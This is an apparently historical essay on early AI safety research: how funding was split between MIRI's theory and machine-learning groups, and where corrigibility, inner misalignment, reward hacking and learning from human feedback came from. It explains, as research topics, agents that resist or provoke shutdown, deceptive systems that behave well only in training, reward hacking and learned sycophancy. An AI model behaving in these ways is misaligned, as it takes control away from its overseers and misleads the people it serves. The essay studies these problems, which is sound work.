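Under the narrow boundary, which covers only people working on the risks of very advanced AI, theory was the best-funded line of technical research in 2014 and 2015. By 2017 machine-learning work received more money, and 2016 is too close to call. Staff estimates are scarcer, but they suggest that theory kept its lead in staff slightly longer.

### MIRI's share of a small field

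The best estimates for the first years come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post from that February. Its author added up what organisations spent on explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The total leaves out people who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. The spreadsheet behind the post allows a rough breakdown, in millions of dollars:

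| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| FHI, including its new strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain safety staff | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0 | 1.92 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| MIRI's share of the total | 54% | 50% | 28% |
| MIRI's share of technical research | about 100% | 70% | 40% |

In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of two organisations. FHI worked mainly on strategy, so nearly all the money for technical research went to MIRI, which spent most of it on agent foundations. This is the strongest support for the dominance claim in the financial records, though the sum was less than a million dollars. MIRI's budgets from before 2013 are of little use for measuring work on theory, because the institute then put most of its effort into outreach.

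MIRI's spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but its share of the field's spending fell because everyone else's grew much faster. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme.

The figures for companies are rough estimates. The post's author asked around about how much time researchers spent on safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year. Most of the company total for 2016 is $1 million for DeepMind. That figure seems too high, because most of DeepMind's safety team arrived at the very end of the year. Halving it would raise MIRI's share of all spending only from 28 to 30 percent, but the difference matters for judging which line of research was ahead.

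### The 2015 grants

The 2016 spending by "everyone else" came mostly from one competition. After the Puerto Rico conference, FLI invited proposals for research on keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk's donation funded the grants, along with $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker set up by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. About 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 teams won grants.

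The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the total for its 2015 AI safety grants at $7.1 million, while the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. MIRI received two of them, worth a combined $299,310, or 4.5 percent of that sum.

Only one of the two grants was for agent foundations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, MIRI planned to use that $250,000 to study agents that accept correction, agents that are part of the world they reason about, and cooperation between agents. The other grant supported AI Impacts, which forecasts how AI will develop and was then a MIRI project. A $36,750 Cambridge project to build software for agents that reason about modified versions of themselves also counts as agent foundations. The two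 agent foundations projects together received $286,750, about 4 percent of the money.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. Stuart Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on aligning AI with human values. Three teams, at Oregon State, Georgia Tech and Stanford, shared about $577,000 to help learning systems recognise when they were likely to fail. That was twice what the two agent foundations projects received. Other winners worked on formal verification, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, financial markets and the effect of AI on jobs.

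One of the winning proposals came from IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory that wanted to test how machines behaved as they gained experience. IDSIA called mathematical proof the "currently prevailing technique" for studying whether a self-modifying machine would stay benevolent, and criticised it for relying on unrealistic assumptions. An outside laboratory therefore evidently saw MIRI's kind of work as the standard approach to that problem, though IDSIA was not describing the whole field.

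The round shows what one set of reviewers chose to fund, not how the whole field spent its money. MIRI's 2015 budget was five times its share of these grants, and those grants ran for up to three years. MIRI's share of the field's spending also depends on when the grants are counted. The Future of Life Institute paid out about $2.6 million in research grants in 2015. AI Impacts assumed that universities would take months to pass the money on, so it counted no spending by the winners until 2016. If all of it were counted in 2015, MIRI's share of spending that year would be about 30 percent rather than 50.

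### Open Philanthropy's doubts about theory

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) committed $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. Most of the research topics it listed concerned human values, such as how an AI could infer them from behaviour and how to allow for people's inconsistency. Russell expected to spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in the first year if the centre was fully funded. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He would not have announced a new centre without much more funding.

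Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year at about the same time. This was the largest grant MIRI had ever received, according to MIRI (2016), and it covered both the agent foundations agenda and the newer one on machine learning. Open Philanthropy first conducted an unusually thorough review, asking MIRI for five of its best recent results. All five came from agent foundations, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

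Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, on self-reference, impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together amounted to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if developers built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress.

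All four advisers, Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so they were judging theory from the standpoint of a rival approach. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and the outside academics had no stake in the rival approach.

Because of the review, Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own judgement and wanted a greater variety of approaches in the field, and partly to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. The grant was therefore not an endorsement of agent foundations, and a tally of grants would make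 theory look more popular with its main funder than it was.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main change was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, one of the five results from the year before. Most of the advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 in February 2019 and another $7,703,750 in 2020.

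The four grants come to $14.6 million, more than two and a half times the grant that launched CHAI, but this total does not show that theory did very well in the growth period. More than half of the money came in 2020, too late to pay for much work before GPT-3. MIRI had also given priority to its private engineering programme since 2017, and the grants were for general support, so they don't show how much went to agent foundations.

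### The $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year. This was twice what MIRI would receive in all four of its grants. If it counts as spending on safety research, it far exceeds all other spending in the field.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shouldn't count as funding for safety research, although it had a safety purpose. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, at a time when most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. The case for the grant rested mainly on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and share responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy hoped this would give him some influence over an organization that might one day build transformative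 AI.

The spreadsheet behind the 2017 estimates includes a forecast that OpenAI would spend about $450,000 on safety staff that year, less than a twentieth of one year's instalment. The forecast may be low, since OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on learning from human preferences a few months later. Even if OpenAI spent four times as much, more than four-fifths of the instalment would have been left for other uses.

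Other grants to machine-learning groups were more specific. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave a Montreal deep-learning institute $2.4 million over four years for technical research on the risks of advanced AI, with two-thirds going to Yoshua Bengio's group.

### A yearly review for donors

Small donors could also consult a long annual review of safety organisations, which one private donor published from 2016 to 2020. It compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent. The reviewer had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its old name and disclosed friendships at several of the organisations. Because the reviews came out year by year, hindsight about large language models could not have affected the earlier ones.

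The 2017 review describes MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI and puts its spending at roughly $1.9 million. MIRI planned to raise this to $3.5 million by 2019 to pay for more researchers and a new engineering team. By comparison, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had spent about $117,000, and AI Impacts had a budget of around $60,000.

The reviewer wanted to know where an extra donation would do the most good, and that determined who got the most space. CHAI had enough money for the time being, so the reviewer gave it less than a quarter of the words given to MIRI. FHI asked to be left out. DeepMind and OpenAI, which weren't asking the review's readers for donations, had no sections of their own and appeared among "other parties". Yet their paper on learning from human preferences was possibly the reviewer's favourite of the year. The reviewer also mentioned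 about 95 papers that took up problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but discussed hardly any of them.

A guide for donors has no reason to assess a team that its readers can't fund. But many people who wanted an overview of the field would have read the same document, and for them it made independent charities more visible than company laboratories. An organisation's size had a similar effect. In 2020 the reviewer acknowledged that the review understated CHAI's output, because CHAI produced so much that the review could cover only a sample, whereas it would fully cover a small organisation with a single report.

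The reviews were hard on theory that had not been written up as papers. When asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI pointed to work on its online forum, including a problem about how agents in a game could stably model one another. The reviewer thought the posts looked interesting but considered them work in progress, and would not give MIRI credit for them until it wrote them up as papers. MIRI had something of a down year judged by its papers alone, though its research might have been speeding up if the posts were counted. The reviewer still gave significant donations to MIRI and GCRI that year, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts.

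### Who spent what in 2017

The spending figures in the donor review and the forecasts in the February 2017 spreadsheet together give a rough account of the field in 2017.

| Organisation | Spending on AI safety, 2017 ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.90 | Donor review |
| FHI, including its strategy centre | 1.80 | Forecast |
| DeepMind safety team | 1.50 | Forecast |
| University teams with technical grants from FLI | 1.00 | Forecast |
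| CHAI | 0.50 | Forecast |
| OpenAI safety staff | 0.45 | Forecast |
| CSER | 0.45 | Donor review: a little under half of £750,000 |
| Google Brain safety staff | 0.15 | Forecast |
| GCRI | 0.12 | Donor review |
| AI Impacts | 0.06 | Donor review |
| Total | 7.93 | |

MIRI was still the biggest spender, but with only 24 percent of the total. Its share of technical research, which leaves out FHI, CSER, GCRI and AI Impacts, was 35 percent. MIRI's share of the total depends heavily on how OpenAI's safety spending is counted. It drops to 11 percent if OpenAI's $10 million instalment replaces the estimate for the company's safety staff, and to 5 percent if the whole $30 million is counted in the year of the award.

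Some of the other entries are probably too low. CHAI's launch grant alone was $1.1 million a year, and using that figure would lower MIRI's share to 22 percent. The table also leaves out ethics centres, outreach and rationality training. AI Impacts included these in its forecast of $10.5 million for the year, and MIRI's $1.9 million would be 18 percent of that total.

These figures are also upper limits for MIRI's agent foundations work, because MIRI paid for engineering too. If half of its budget went to theory, which is only a guess, its theorists had about an eighth of the money in the table.

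MIRI was the largest organisation in the field in 2017, but its kind of work made up well under half of the total. Outsiders could easily have thought it made up most of the field, both because of MIRI's size and because its budget was much easier to find than its rivals'. MIRI ran public fundraisers and explained what it would do with the money, while outsiders had to estimate DeepMind's safety budget from gossip about who had joined.

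### Researchers

At the end of 2016, according to AI Impacts, MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. This last range may be for each company or for both together, but either way MIRI had between half and two-thirds of the technical safety researchers at these four organisations.

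That share is higher than MIRI's share of technical spending in 2016, mostly because it leaves out universities. Academics with FLI grants often worked on safety only part-time, and nobody seems to have added up their hours. If each of the roughly 20 university teams with technical grants had contributed a quarter of a full-time researcher, they would have added five people and lowered MIRI's share to between 37 and 45 percent. Some of MIRI's seven were also working on its machine-learning agenda.

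Salaries affect the comparison less than one might expect. AI Impacts warned that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI could appear to cost ten times as much without doing more work. But MIRI's budget of $1.75 million works out at $250,000 per research fellow, including support staff and other costs, which is not far below the post's assumption of $300,000 for companies.

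### When theory lost its lead

In 2016, the three company teams, CHAI and seven FLI projects on learning values or making machine learning more reliable together spent about $2.2 million, compared with MIRI's $1.8 million. The gap is smaller than the possible error in DeepMind's figure alone. If DeepMind spent half the amount listed in the spreadsheet, MIRI was still slightly ahead.

For 2017, the estimate for the same machine-learning groups is about $3 million, compared with $1.9 million for MIRI. The true figure would have to be more than a third lower for MIRI to have kept its lead, and some of MIRI's money was no longer going to theory. So 2017 is the first year in which machine-learning work was clearly better funded than theory. By then, strategy research at FHI and elsewhere had also grown to about the size of MIRI.

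This treats machine-learning safety as a single line of research, although its researchers worked on many different problems. In early 2017, AI Impacts instead compared individual agendas, calling MIRI's the largest coherent research project in the field and urging more support for rivals such as the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By that standard, theory may have kept its lead for another year or more, but the records don't show when it ended. MIRI's budget continued to rise after 2017, but it kept most of its new work private and did not publish how it split its spending between theory and engineering. Outsiders could only guess at the companies' safety budgets.

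## Where four central ideas came from

Agent foundations could have led early AI safety research through its influence, even though it produced a minority of the papers and lost its lead in funding by 2017. This is the strongest defence of the dominance claim, because counting papers or funding can't refute it. One way to test it is to find out who first stated the ideas that safety researchers still use, and whether later researchers got them from that source.

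Four central ideas in AI safety are corrigibility (an AI's acceptance of correction), inner misalignment (when a trained system acquires a goal other than the training goal), reward hacking, and learning from human feedback. All four were in print before GPT-3. This section measures influence, and its search for origins covers machine learning and economics as well as the narrow field.

### Corrigibility

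MIRI released the first paper on corrigibility in October 2014 and, in *New paper* (2014), called corrigibility a new problem area in Friendly AI research. Three of the paper's four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at FHI. In the paper, *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) used the word "corrigible" for an AI that tolerates, or even helps with, its creators' attempts to correct it or switch it off. They did not expect such cooperation by default. An agent has a reason to resist being given a new goal, because it will then usually achieve less of its current one.

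They studied the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose the agent scores points for doing its normal job if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. If shutting down earns too few points, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button. If it earns too many, the agent will try to get them to press it, perhaps by frightening them.

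One way to remove both incentives is to make the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. For any first action *a*, let N(*a*) be the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and S(*a*) the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. The designers add N(*a*) − S(*a*) to the shutdown score, so the agent expects S(*a*) + N(*a*) − S(*a*) = N(*a*) if somebody presses the button, the same as if nobody does. It gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, and it still shuts down when told to.

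But S(*a*) has cancelled out, so the agent no longer cares how well a shutdown would go. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, it won't try to ensure that the machinery also stops. The agent can also exploit the correction. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, N(*a*) is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and N(*a*) rises to 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

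Soares and colleagues compared this second flaw to a known criticism of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the flaw. This ties corrigibility to the core of agent foundations, although Soares and Fallenstein's agenda listed it under tolerance of human error, apart from decision theory and logical uncertainty. The work also used a method typical of MIRI, proving theorems about an idealised agent. Of the four ideas, corrigibility is the one most plausibly traced to agent foundations.

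Even so, MIRI had earlier work to draw on. Armstrong had described the indifference technique in an FHI report in 2010, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent agent would try to protect its goals. The older research on adjustable autonomy had also dealt with when a machine should defer to a person.

The idea of corrigibility spread faster than the mathematics. By 2019, according to *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, researchers were describing a corrigible AI as one that tries to keep people in control. One proposal was to train a second AI to find situations in which the first would behave incorrigibly, and then train the first not to. This doesn't require a formula for the first AI's goals. Carey and Everitt (2023) discussed corrigibility in *Human Control*, a paper at an established academic conference on uncertainty in AI.

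In January 2026, Nayebi (2026), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, restated the five requirements from the 2015 paper for a machine ethics workshop. The agent should shut down when asked, should neither stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button nor cause them to press it, should build only successors that also obey the button, and should otherwise do its job. This is clear evidence that the 2015 paper had a direct influence on work eleven years later. But researchers still consider the problem largely unsolved, so MIRI's lasting contribution was the question and a way to judge answers to it.

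### Inner misalignment

The term "inner alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is much harder to classify. The paper considers what happens when training produces a neural network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. Training rewards the network for what it does, so it can end up with any goal that leads to good results in training.

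For example, programmers might train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the learned goal match the training goal. Outer alignment is the task of choosing a training goal that matches what the programmers want.

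Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a system that understands it is in training and behaves well only to avoid modification. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that pursues its programmers' goal until it is powerful enough to resist correction, and they credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the name "treacherous turn" for this behavior. Hubinger and colleagues added a detailed account of how ordinary machine-learning methods might produce such an agent.

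MIRI has a good claim to credit. It supported the research, and one of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant, worked there. The paper also set out to replace the older idea of "optimization daemons". Yudkowsky had written about that idea, which grew out of discussions of evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people want many other things and sometimes choose not to have children.

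The authors' contributions and careers make the link to MIRI less clear. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has five authors, and all but Garrabrant contributed equally to the forum version (evhub, 2019). Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI when AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him, but he had earlier interned at OpenAI, where he worked on theoretical safety research with Christiano.

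*Risks from Learned Optimization* also cites a mix of sources. MIRI's web page for the paper lists 35 references. Five have an author from MIRI, and none of those five is mainly about decision theory, logical uncertainty or self-reference. Christiano wrote or co-wrote seven, and many of the rest are ordinary machine-learning papers.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest work was in meta-learning, where researchers train a network to learn new tasks by itself. By 2016 two teams had reported networks that seemed to run their own learning procedure. Researchers who infer people's goals from their behaviour had noticed that the same behaviour can fit several goals, which is the difficulty with the red doors. Hubinger and colleagues also borrowed a 1997 analysis from economics, about an absent-minded driver who can't tell which junction he has reached. They used it to show that a deceptive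 AI might do best to misbehave at random if it couldn't tell whether it was still in training.

The paper by Hubinger and colleagues is best described as work from MIRI's circle in a different style. It is about what gradient descent does to neural networks, and its arguments are mostly informal. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* discusses learned optimisers under the same heading as agents that are part of their own environment, a MIRI subject, so at least one well-informed contemporary saw a connection. But a definition of agent foundations wide enough to include the paper would also include a good deal of prosaic alignment.

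Some researchers soon preferred to describe the problem without mentioning optimisation, saying instead that an AI's abilities can carry over to new situations when its goals do not. This description is still used. Recent research on corrigible goals lists this failure as one reason developers might need to correct an AI even if they specified its goal perfectly, and it cites a 2022 paper by Rohin Shah and others rather than the 2019 one.

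### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did the most to turn reward hacking into a research topic for machine learning. Amodei and colleagues defined it as finding an easy solution that satisfies the formal goal but perverts the designer's intent. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Because more cleaning normally uses more supplies, designers might instead reward the robot for using them, and it might then pour bleach down the drain.

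The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues found another precedent in online advertising, where a program that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, so clicks are no longer a good measure of which ones are most useful. Theorists had also studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and had described a hypothetical box that lets an agent distort what it sees.

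MIRI was one of several contributors to this history. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that it had studied wireheading "at a more philosophical level", but their discussion of reward hacking cites none of the MIRI papers they list. Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar point in 2014, arguing that an agent with a high score on a well-known formal measure of intelligence would probably seize control of its own observations instead of changing the world as its designers wanted.

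Both groups also used the 2002 experiment in which an evolved circuit became a radio. The experiment came from researchers in evolutionary computing, and anyone interested in unexpected solutions could have found it there. The shared example therefore doesn't prove borrowing, although Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, certainly knew MIRI's work. Without MIRI, Goodhart's law and the faults in advertising systems would have given machine-learning researchers most of what they needed.

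### Learning from human feedback

The usual starting point for this idea in safety research is the 2017 paper by researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, in which agents learned from people's choices between short clips. Amodei and colleagues had outlined much of the approach a year earlier. They wanted ways to train an AI when checking its work properly every time would take too long. One suggestion was to train a model to predict the reward from a small number of checks, and let the agent learn from the predictions. They proposed testing this on Atari games, which the 2017 team later used. Their discussion drew heavily on an informal essay by one of the six co-authors, published on Christiano's blog.

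Reinforcement learning researchers had worked on parts of this idea first. Amodei and colleagues cited an earlier study that used direct human feedback as the reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published a method for inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. Soares and Fallenstein called this kind of method a good start on teaching an AI human values. They also wanted systems that would notice when their training examples were ambiguous and ask people for guidance. MIRI had therefore identified a closely related problem, but the partial solution it cited came from Berkeley.

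OpenAI's work on language models led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *What just happened?* recounts that human raters preferred the results of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times as large that had learned only from examples. According to the same retrospective, a far-sighted researcher interested only in more capable AI would have done little in this series of papers differently. If so, somebody would probably have developed the method even without any theory of alignment, because it made the product better.

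Human feedback has also become a source of reward hacking. An AI trained to give answers people approve of can learn to flatter them, as OpenAI found in 2025 after releasing an overly sycophantic model. Research on corrigible goals now also uses this case as an example of why developers need to be able to change an AI's goals after release.

### What Christiano's change of approach shows

Christiano is the best evidence that agent foundations influenced the field through people. He had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing substantial alignment research by 2013. Soares and Fallenstein relied on his work at several points in their agenda. They cited him on how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign probabilities to logical statements and on how to work out what a person would want after much more thought, which he had sketched. They also cited his answer to what probabilities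 the reasoner should start from, but did not find it fully satisfactory.

Within three years he had argued for prosaic alignment and co-written both *Concrete Problems* and the 2017 paper on human preferences. He had spent years in MIRI's circle thinking about how to control an AI more capable than its overseers, and he kept working on that question afterward. He meant human feedback to be a step toward answering it. Around 2018 he was also developing iterated amplification, in which an AI helps a person break a hard question into easier ones and then trains on the combined answers, so that oversight can keep up with the AI's abilities.

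But he left most of the technical content behind. The 2017 method does not depend on probabilities for logical statements or on agents that reason about themselves. According to *What just happened?*, even the theory behind iterated amplification quickly became disconnected from OpenAI's engineering. Christiano's career therefore supports the view that MIRI's circle helped shape the questions he worked on, but it offers little evidence that his answers came from agent foundations.

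Christiano knew agent foundations well and had contributed to it, but he decided that a different approach was worth pursuing. Hubinger later moved the other way, from an internship at OpenAI to MIRI, where he continued to work on machine learning. People carried ideas in both directions, so the fact that someone worked on both approaches does not show which influenced the other. Several people who worked with Christiano on human feedback, including Dario Amodei, had no comparable background in agent foundations.

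### From origin to influence to dominance

People who defend the dominance claim argue that agent foundations researchers were the first to state the ideas that the field is now organised around. They say later researchers got these ideas from agent foundations and would otherwise have reached them much later or not at all. They conclude that agent foundations led the field through this influence, however few people worked on it.

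The first step holds for corrigibility but not for reward hacking or human feedback. It holds for inner misalignment only if agent foundations includes nearly everything written in MIRI's circle. MIRI spent most of its effort on subjects such as logical uncertainty and self-reference, which produced none of the four ideas. Corrigibility was something of a side topic in MIRI's programme, though it had more success elsewhere than any of the programme's other ideas.

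Four ideas are a small sample, and a different choice could change the result. Adding interpretability or robustness would credit more ideas to machine learning, while adding the treacherous turn would credit more to Bostrom and the people around him. But it would be hard to make a list of widely used ideas in which most came from decision theory or logic.

Machine-learning researchers can also object to the second step by saying that they were reaching similar ideas independently. Meta-learning researchers trained networks that had their own learning procedures without help from MIRI, and engineers knew that programs exploit badly chosen measures. This objection is weakest for corrigibility. By mid-2016 Amodei and colleagues could cite other work on AI systems that let people switch them off, but one of the papers was by Armstrong and a DeepMind researcher, so it was hardly independent.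 Another came from Russell's group, which proposed making the AI uncertain about what people want. Soares and colleagues had already considered and rejected a version of that approach. They imagined an AI that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure which drugs would do this best. It would willingly learn about the drugs, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

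Defenders of agent foundations can reply that researchers may use similar techniques to study different questions. Robustness researchers mostly wanted to know whether a system would perform worse in unfamiliar conditions, while Hubinger and colleagues asked whether it might perform very well at the wrong thing. An engineer who finds a program exploiting its reward fixes the bug, but MIRI asked what would happen if the program were clever enough to prevent the fix. Amodei and colleagues were partly responding to such questions. They noted that much of the public discussion of accidents had been about superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, and they proposed a more practical approach.

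This reply is persuasive up to a point, but the credit belongs to a wider group than agent foundations researchers. Bostrom and Armstrong were at Oxford, and Yudkowsky helped set the questions mainly through his writing about risk. Some of the questions were older than MIRI, dating back at least to Wiener's warning in 1960. By the mid-1990s, AI researchers had called for ways to formalise the rule that robots must not harm people. MIRI's circle showed leadership by keeping such questions under discussion and making them more precise when few others were interested, though this was different from leading the research that followed.

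People who know the field still disagree about this. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter asked where the concepts of deception and inner misalignment had come from, along with general methods of interpretability. The commenter gave theoretical safety research more of the credit than machine learning, but conceded that these ideas were "not fully agent foundations" and wondered whether a broader name would be better. Another participant listed promising research outside agent foundations, including work on games with many agents and a causal theory of agents. The reply was that both counted as agent foundations. If the term is used that loosely, almost any conceptual advance can be credited to theory.

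An early contributor to agent foundations was much more modest in the same discussion. The 2014 work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other credits this person with its main result. The contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems that companies are now building, and described the subject as "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. The comment is about the present, so it doesn't rule out an earlier influence on how people framed the problem. It still carries some weight, because people seldom understate the importance of their own work.

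## Histories told by researchers in the field since 2023

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Richard Ngo, who have both worked at OpenAI, describe theory as a large part of AI safety, but they draw opposite lessons. In 2023 Aschenbrenner argued that too many alignment researchers were doing theory instead of experimenting on real models. In 2026 Ngo argued that the field had given up a promising science to do engineering. In a 2026 memoir, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, recounts the field's history as seen from university AI laboratories, where few people took AI safety seriously.

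All three have roughly the narrow field in mind, and none counts papers or researchers by type of work. Aschenbrenner makes a loose claim about staff in 2023. Krueger writes about acceptance among machine-learning researchers since 2013, and Ngo writes mostly about intellectual leadership and money from the early days of LessWrong onward.

### Theory as a detour

Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had once assumed plenty of people were working on the problem. Anyone who saw how many people online were worrying about AI might have assumed the same. When he looked more closely, he found about 300 technical safety researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 employees were on the team that studied how to align systems too capable for people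 to supervise. This is a first-hand report of visibility bias, though it concerns the size of the field and not the mix of work within it.

Aschenbrenner thought many of the 300 were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He discussed five lines of work that he believed covered most of the field. Three involved real models: interpretability, learning from human feedback, and attempts to extend human feedback to more capable systems with help from other AI. He was sceptical of MIRI's work on decision theory and of Paul Christiano's latest project, which he described as an attempt to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs.

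He didn't say how many people worked on each, so "many" could mean a majority or a fairly small minority. His complaint also covers more than agent foundations, since Christiano's project was not a study of idealised agents.

Aschenbrenner compared alignment research with the years before GPT-3 only once, writing that it was becoming a real science, in which researchers could run experiments and not just thought experiments, and that this was very different from five years earlier. Taken literally, that is wrong, because DeepMind and OpenAI had already trained agents from human feedback by 2018. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that in 2019 he and two colleagues on DeepMind's safety team worked on virtual characters that learned to follow instructions in ordinary language. Aschenbrenner's statement is more plausible if he meant that the models of 2018 were too weak for experiments to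 reveal much about aligning very capable AI. Evan Hubinger said something similar in an interview with McLean.

A commenter on LessWrong thought that Aschenbrenner's remarks about MIRI could mislead people into thinking its researchers had expected decision theory to work on deep-learning systems. According to the commenter, earlier research of this kind aimed to design new algorithms that would be easier to align.

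The commenter quoted a 2019 talk in which Christiano compared two ways to build AI. Developers could build a system whose beliefs people can read and whose reasoning they understand, or they could optimise a black box until it performs well. Someone who thinks the first kind is easier to align can reduce the burden of making AI safe by helping to advance it. Christiano attributed this view to MIRI and said it was not very unusual among academics.

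If the commenter is right, early theorists ignored machine learning not out of a preference for abstraction but because they were betting that a different technology would produce powerful AI first. Deep learning did so instead. This reply doesn't make their theory a useful guide to aligning the systems of 2023, all of which were black boxes of the kind MIRI had hoped to avoid.

### Theory as a science the field gave up

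Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. He was fairly dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but later took it up, about two years before he wrote *What just happened?*, a sequence of posts on the last decade of alignment research. He acknowledged that readers could see him as promoting his own line of work.

Ngo thinks deep scientific progress means developing new concepts that fit together and eventually replace an older way of thinking, as Newton's and Darwin's did. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that still consistently aims at this, though he also sees promise in some interpretability work. As an example of the engineering attitude he dislikes, he reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him the best way to follow the company's progress on alignment was to use its chatbot, Claude, and see how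 aligned it was.

Ngo's evidence for an earlier, more scientific period is a list of ideas. Some come from agent foundations, including work on decision theory and the 2013 result on probability and the definability of truth, which a logic professor told him should be in every logic textbook. The list also includes Robin Hanson's prediction markets, early work on cryptocurrency, and Nick Bostrom's writing on how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Ngo is praising the quality of a whole community's thinking, and his list can't show what share of that community's work was agent foundations.

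Ngo (2026) had already made part of this argument in a February post, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He wrote that alignment researchers had concepts that machine-learning researchers could not fit into their own way of thinking. Even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in plain language, which large language models later made ordinary, seemed wrong to people who expected to set its goals with a reward function.

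He concluded that trying to win over machine-learning researchers had been a significant mistake, because it wasted time and translating the concepts sometimes muddled them. He counted one of his own papers among these efforts, along with a formal MIRI paper on why agents with different goals would seek similar means. He still thought highly of MIRI's former agent foundations team.

### Open Philanthropy's money and MIRI's plans

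Ngo blames much of the change on Open Philanthropy. He writes that less than 10 percent of its 2017 AI safety funding went to MIRI. But his total includes the grant to OpenAI, most of which probably did not pay for safety research. Without that grant, MIRI received about 27 percent and university groups received the rest. Ngo also writes that MIRI became a small niche in the field it had founded. That may be true of later years, but in 2017 MIRI was probably still the biggest spender in the narrow field.

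He also quotes Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, who in 2017 gave a reason for not funding MIRI more generously. Dewey said that agent foundations had not gained much support among AI researchers, so it would do little to attract new people. He thought MIRI was about the right size. Dewey wrote this before GPT-3, so hindsight about the model can't have influenced him.

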